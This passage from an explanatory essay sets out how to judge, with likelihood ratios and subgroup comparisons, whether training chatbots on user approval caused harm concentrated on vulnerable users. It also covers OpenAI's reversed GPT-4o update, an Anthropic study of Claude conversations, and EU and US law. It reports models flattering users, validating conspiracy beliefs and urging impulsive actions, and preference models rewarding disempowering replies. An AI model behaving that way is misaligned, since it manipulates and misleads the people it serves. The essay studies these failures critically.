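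The reward can also change as people adapt. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point engagement scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. Over the same period, people became sadder about ending conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Training on first-day ratings, fourth-week ratings or return visits could therefore each favour different behaviour, and possibly harm different users.

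### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour for all users in April 2025 and reversed the change within days. This was a natural experiment, an event that resembles an experiment but was not planned as one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

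The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

This fits the prediction that training on approval makes a chatbot more agreeable, but the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed in combination with the others. Suppose the ratings alone would raise agreement with bad plans by 1 point, the other changes alone would do the same, and all of them together would raise it by 6. Adding the ratings to the old version would then have an effect of 1 point, while removing them from the new version would have an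 effect of 5. A developer who reported only one of these figures could make the ratings seem almost harmless or almost entirely to blame.

Before the release, OpenAI compared the update with the existing version on a small number of users. Aggregate measures, such as ratings and patterns of use, seemed favourable. OpenAI's account gives no results by user group, so we can't tell whether the update increased bad advice mainly for people who reward agreement or equally for everyone.

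Someone with access to the conversations could still estimate the difference between groups, even though the full release left no control group. Shahn (2023), in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, gives a short proof. Each group's change between the periods before and after an update is the sum of the update's effect and the change that would have happened anyway. If the second part is the same for both groups, subtraction removes it:

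change in group 1 − change in group 2 = effect on group 1 − effect on group 2

The method doesn't estimate either effect separately, and Shahn calls its assumption of "subgroup parallel trends" extremely strong and untestable. Suppose harmful replies to distressed users rose from 6% to 15%, while those to other users rose from 4% to 7%. The estimate is 9 − 3, or 6 points. But the full update was in use mainly over a weekend, when distressed people may ask about riskier plans. If harmful replies to them had typically risen by 2 points more than those to other users on earlier weekends, the estimate would fall to 4. The additional gap should also close once the earlier version is restored, if the update caused it.

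OpenAI's test before the release could provide better evidence because both versions were in use at the same time. If the company assigned the versions at random, it could compare them within each group without assuming parallel trends. To isolate the effect of the ratings, it could train one version with them and one without, keep everything else the same, and send both the same stored messages.

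OpenAI also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. We would expect this if memory supplied cues about a minority of users, but a few unusually long conversations could have the same result. Running both versions with and without each user's stored memories would help distinguish these explanations. If the ratings increased harmful agreement mainly when the model could see those memories, and mainly with users who reward agreement, that would be evidence that training on approval had taught the model to use the memories as cues.

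## How far the evidence should move belief

If ChatGPT's harmful agreement depended on both the ratings and the stored memories, few causes other than training on approval would account for it. Many causes would account for a cluster of harmed teenagers. The likelihood ratio expresses this difference as a number:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the objective shaped the system / probability of the result under the best rival explanation

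The best rival is the plausible alternative that makes the result most probable. A ratio above 1 supports the objective, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To update a belief, convert its probability into odds (30% becomes 0.3/0.7, or 0.43) and multiply:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A result can be almost certain under the objective and still provide almost no evidence for it. If the probability that lonely users suffer most is 95% under the objective and 90% under the best rival explanation, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06.

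### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented. An investigator starts with a 30% belief that training on approval shaped an assistant's behaviour. The best rival is that the assistant treats everyone alike, but some groups are more susceptible. The investigator then obtains three results:

| Result | Probability if the objective shaped the system | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
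|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group predicted to suffer most does so | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| All the groups fall in the predicted order | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 51% |
| The pattern moves as predicted when the developer changes the objective | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |

The order of the groups adds little evidence because susceptibility predicts much the same order. But susceptibility gives no reason to expect the pattern to change when the objective changes, so the 0.05 allows only for chance and experimental error. Seeing the pattern change with the objective would have raised belief from 30% to 87% by itself.

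That result is strong only if the developer changed nothing else. Suppose the second version also had new safety examples, which gave the pattern a 40% chance of moving anyway. The ratio would fall from 16 to 2, and the final belief from 94% to 67%.

People with different starting beliefs can use the same ratios:

| Starting belief | After the first two results | After all three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 67% |
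| 30% | 51% | 94% |
| 60% | 78% | 98% |

The starting belief should come from evidence other than the pattern, such as what the company has published about its training. If a company has announced that it trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did, nobody needs to infer the objective. The remaining question is whether that objective caused the pattern.

### Results that depend on each other

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent under each explanation, so that learning one doesn't change the probability of another. That assumption is false in this example, because the order already includes the first result. The groups can't all fall in the predicted order unless the group predicted to suffer most does suffer most.

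If 0.8 and 0.5 are the probabilities of the complete order, the ratio for both results together is 1.6 instead of 2.4, and belief reaches 41% instead of 51%. This mistake could change the verdict in a civil case where the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. It matters less once the developer has changed the objective, because belief reaches 92% instead of 94%.

A shared source of error can do more damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the language model scoring the replies has a bias that would produce all three results whatever had shaped the system. With the original figures for the other 90%, the probability of all three results is:

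- if the objective shaped the system: 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.62
- under the rival: 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.11

The combined ratio falls from 38 to about 5.4, and the final belief falls from 94% to 70%. More tests with the same scoring model can't raise the ratio above 10 or the belief above 81%. Asking people to score a sample of the replies would therefore be more useful than another thousand automatic scores.

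### Where the probabilities come from

Comparing the objective with a weak rival can easily exaggerate the evidence. If there are five groups, the predicted one has a 20% chance of coming first by coincidence. The first result has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 when coincidence is the only rival, which would raise belief from 30% to 66%, but belief would rise only to 39% if the rival were susceptibility.

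The comparison with the best rival is somewhat too cautious if other explanations are also possible. If the investigator's remaining 70% consists of 40% for susceptibility and 30% for coincidence, the first result raises belief to 47%. The investigator should also leave some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of, though nobody can calculate how well they would predict the result.

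Searching for an objective after seeing the harm also weakens the evidence. A prediction made in advance for four groups has a 1 in 16 chance of being right by luck, so a correct one can favour the proposed objective over luck by up to 16 to 1. An investigator who tries six definitions of engagement after seeing the results has six chances to find a match by luck, which can lower that maximum to 16 to 6, or about 2.7 to 1.

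Most of these probabilities are judgements, and investigators should report how much the answer depends on them. For example, the probability of the first result if the rival explanation is true was set at 0.6. If it could reasonably be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, belief after that result could range from 33% to 49%. A developer could replace some of the guesswork by training 20 small models for other objectives and counting how often the predicted group still suffers most.

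### When a study finds nothing

How much it matters that a study didn't find the predicted pattern depends on the study's power, which is the chance that it would have detected a real effect. Suppose the objective, if it shaped the system, raises the risk of harm by 10 percentage points more for 2% of users than for everyone else, and no other explanation predicts such a difference.

Under the earlier assumptions, a trial with 14,400 people has an 80% chance of detecting this difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers belief from 30% to 8%. A trial with 1,000 people has only about an 11% chance of detecting the difference, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 0.93, which lowers belief only from 30% to 29%.

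The smaller trial's 95% confidence interval would extend about 27 percentage points on either side of its estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore be compatible with the predicted effect of 10 points, and with a much worse one. A company that presented this trial as proof of safety would be misleading people. A paired test that failed to find the effect in thousands of messages from the 2% would be much stronger evidence, provided the messages contained the cues that real users give.

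### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The same method shows how much we can learn from a large study of a deployed assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. After an initial screening, a version of Claude rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe".

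Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorting beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorting value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorting actions. In some severe cases, Claude told people they were right to believe that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs.

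About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and the more often it showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on Claude's advice.

The association has several possible causes other than Claude exploiting vulnerable people, although it looks like the first step towards showing that Claude does so. People in crisis may make different requests, and according to Sharma and colleagues, users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gave them. People in crisis may also talk more about relationships, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Two of the three ratings also depend heavily on what the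 user does. For example, a conversation can be rated "severe" for value judgements because the user "systematically outsources moral judgment".

The rating instructions also create part of the association. The model was instructed to treat validation of a false belief as more serious when the stakes are high, for example in a mental health crisis. A crisis is also a sign of vulnerability, so the same fact can raise both ratings. Because the model rated vulnerability from the whole conversation, it may sometimes have recorded distress that the conversation caused.

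Errors in Claude's ratings could also matter. To check them, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude's ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is reassuring about the general trend, but 50 conversations are too few to check the rarest ratings. Of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening, Claude rated roughly 1,140 as severe for distorting beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 200 of the screened conversations, almost half of the severe cases would be mistakes.

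### Ratings and the preference model

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. The proportion fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

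These ratings suggest that optimising for immediate approval could reward harmful replies. They don't measure the gap in reward between harmful replies and alternatives, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also don't report the ratings separately for vulnerable users, so we can't tell whether the gap is larger for them.

A more direct test used a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons between replies. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used best-of-N selection with the preference model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Increasing N did not much change the share of disempowering replies.

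By the covariance theorem, this means that disempowerment and reward had little correlation on average across these conversations. Opposite correlations in different conversations may have cancelled out. The preference model did favour disempowering replies in some cases, including one where an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten asked the assistant to decide what to do next. Both replies recommended food before more work, but the model gave a higher score to the one that didn't hand the decision back. (This example also shows that a reply can count as disempowering without being obviously harmful.)

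If the preference model favours such replies mainly when users are in distress, optimising for its scores could still concentrate them on vulnerable people. Separate results for distressed and other users would show whether the model has this preference. Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already been trained, the test shows only what further selection would do. We would need replies from an earlier version to find out what the original training did. The grading model was also inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect.

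### What the Claude study supports

Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that training on approval made Claude's replies more disempowering for vulnerable users. These illustrative figures treat the three findings as independent:

| Finding | Probability if training on approval had this effect | Probability under the best rival | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment potential rises with vulnerability | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
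| Users rate these conversations above average | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The preference model is neutral on average | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The combined ratio is 0.79, which lowers belief to about 25%. A reader who gave the preference model test less weight, with a ratio of 0.8, would end at 35%. Despite the number of conversations, the study should leave most people close to where they started on this question.

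The data give limited support to the weakest of the four claims that people draw from concentrated harm, which is that the system behaves differently towards different groups. Sending Claude the same request with and without signs of a crisis would test that claim much better. The study doesn't compare Claude before and after training, so it can't show that training caused a difference or that a particular objective did. It also provides no evidence that Anthropic intended a difference.

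Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months, and the people giving ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any model. Sending the same stored messages to the older and newer models would show how much of the increase came from Claude's behaviour.

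Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four researchers worked there, and Claude models supplied both the ratings and the replies. Outsiders can reuse the published rating instructions on other assistants, but they can't check the private conversations. A company may be less willing to publish an incriminating result than a reassuring one, so the neutral result of the preference model test deserves somewhat less weight than an independent one would. Selective publication is less likely to explain the finding that users approve of potentially harmful conversations, because that finding is unwelcome for Anthropic.

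### "The objective, or the effect" in European law

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision it will inform. If discovering a harmful objective would prevent five times as much damage as an audit costs, the audit is worthwhile whenever the probability of finding one exceeds 20%. In the invented example, concentrated harm raised belief to 39%, which would justify an audit but would not be enough to conclude that the system was optimised for a harmful objective.

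The law can also change what has to be proved. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban has been in force since February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

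A regulator doesn't have to discover what the developer optimised, because an effect is enough. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban doesn't necessarily require intent, but it does require a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the change in behaviour and the harm. A randomised trial showing that a chatbot leads children into dangerous behaviour would be strong evidence of such an effect, even if it were weak evidence about the training objective. But the guidelines are not binding. The final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

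Unequal harm alone is not enough to show exploitation, which the European Commission defines as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way. In the Commission's view, a system that disproportionately affects disadvantaged people because of accidental bias in its training data doesn't automatically qualify. It distinguishes this from deliberate targeting, including through close proxies such as postcodes, so a company might not be able to defend itself by showing that its system responded to a proxy for poverty rather than to poverty itself. A company may also count as exploiting disadvantaged people if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and that serious harm is likely, but doesn't take appropriate steps to correct it. Internal research can therefore affect a company's legal position even when it provides no evidence of what the system was optimised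 for.

Loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting it may instead violate Article 5(1)(a), which bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques. According to the Commission, these can include manipulation that a system learned because human feedback rewarded it, even if nobody intended it. The Commission doesn't consider incidental manipulation purposeful if the company has taken suitable precautions against likely serious harm. Evidence about the objective could help show whether manipulation was incidental. The thumbs-up assistant's flattery earned the reward, so it wasn't incidental, though the damage to users was.

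### "Because of" or "in spite of" in American law

American equal-protection law sets a much harder test. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that put qualified veterans ahead of all other applicants for civil service jobs. A woman who was not a veteran had repeatedly ranked below male veterans with lower test scores. According to the encyclopedia entry *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney 442 U.S. 256 (1979)*, fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, but the Court upheld the law by 7 votes to 2.

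*Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause* (Weinzweig, 1983) explains that the U.S. Supreme Court had decided before *Feeney* that unequal impact alone did not justify heightened scrutiny. In *Feeney*, the Court accepted that the harm to women was foreseeable but still required proof that lawmakers had chosen the policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," that harm.

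This test applies to governments, so it could matter if a state agency used an AI system, but it would not normally decide a lawsuit against a private developer. It still shows that a pattern of harm reveals little about intent. Suppose an agency trains a benefits assistant to maximise approval, knowing that this will produce worse advice for disabled people. If the agency wanted high ratings and tolerated the bad advice, it acted in spite of the harm. Changing the objective might prove beyond reasonable doubt that training on approval caused the unequal advice, but it wouldn't show why the agency chose that objective.

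The earlier calculation also extends to intent. Suppose the investigator starts with a 30% belief that the objective shaped the system, including a 10% belief that the agency chose the objective because of its adverse effect on the group. The three results raise the first probability to 94% and the probability of intent to 31%. More results of the same kind could never raise the probability of intent above a third, because intended and unintended optimisation predict the same pattern.

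An internal document could distinguish intended from unintended harm. If investigators would find a memo welcoming the harm in 50% of cases where the agency intended it and 2% of cases where it did not, the likelihood ratio is 25. Finding the memo would then raise the probability of intent from 31% to 92%.
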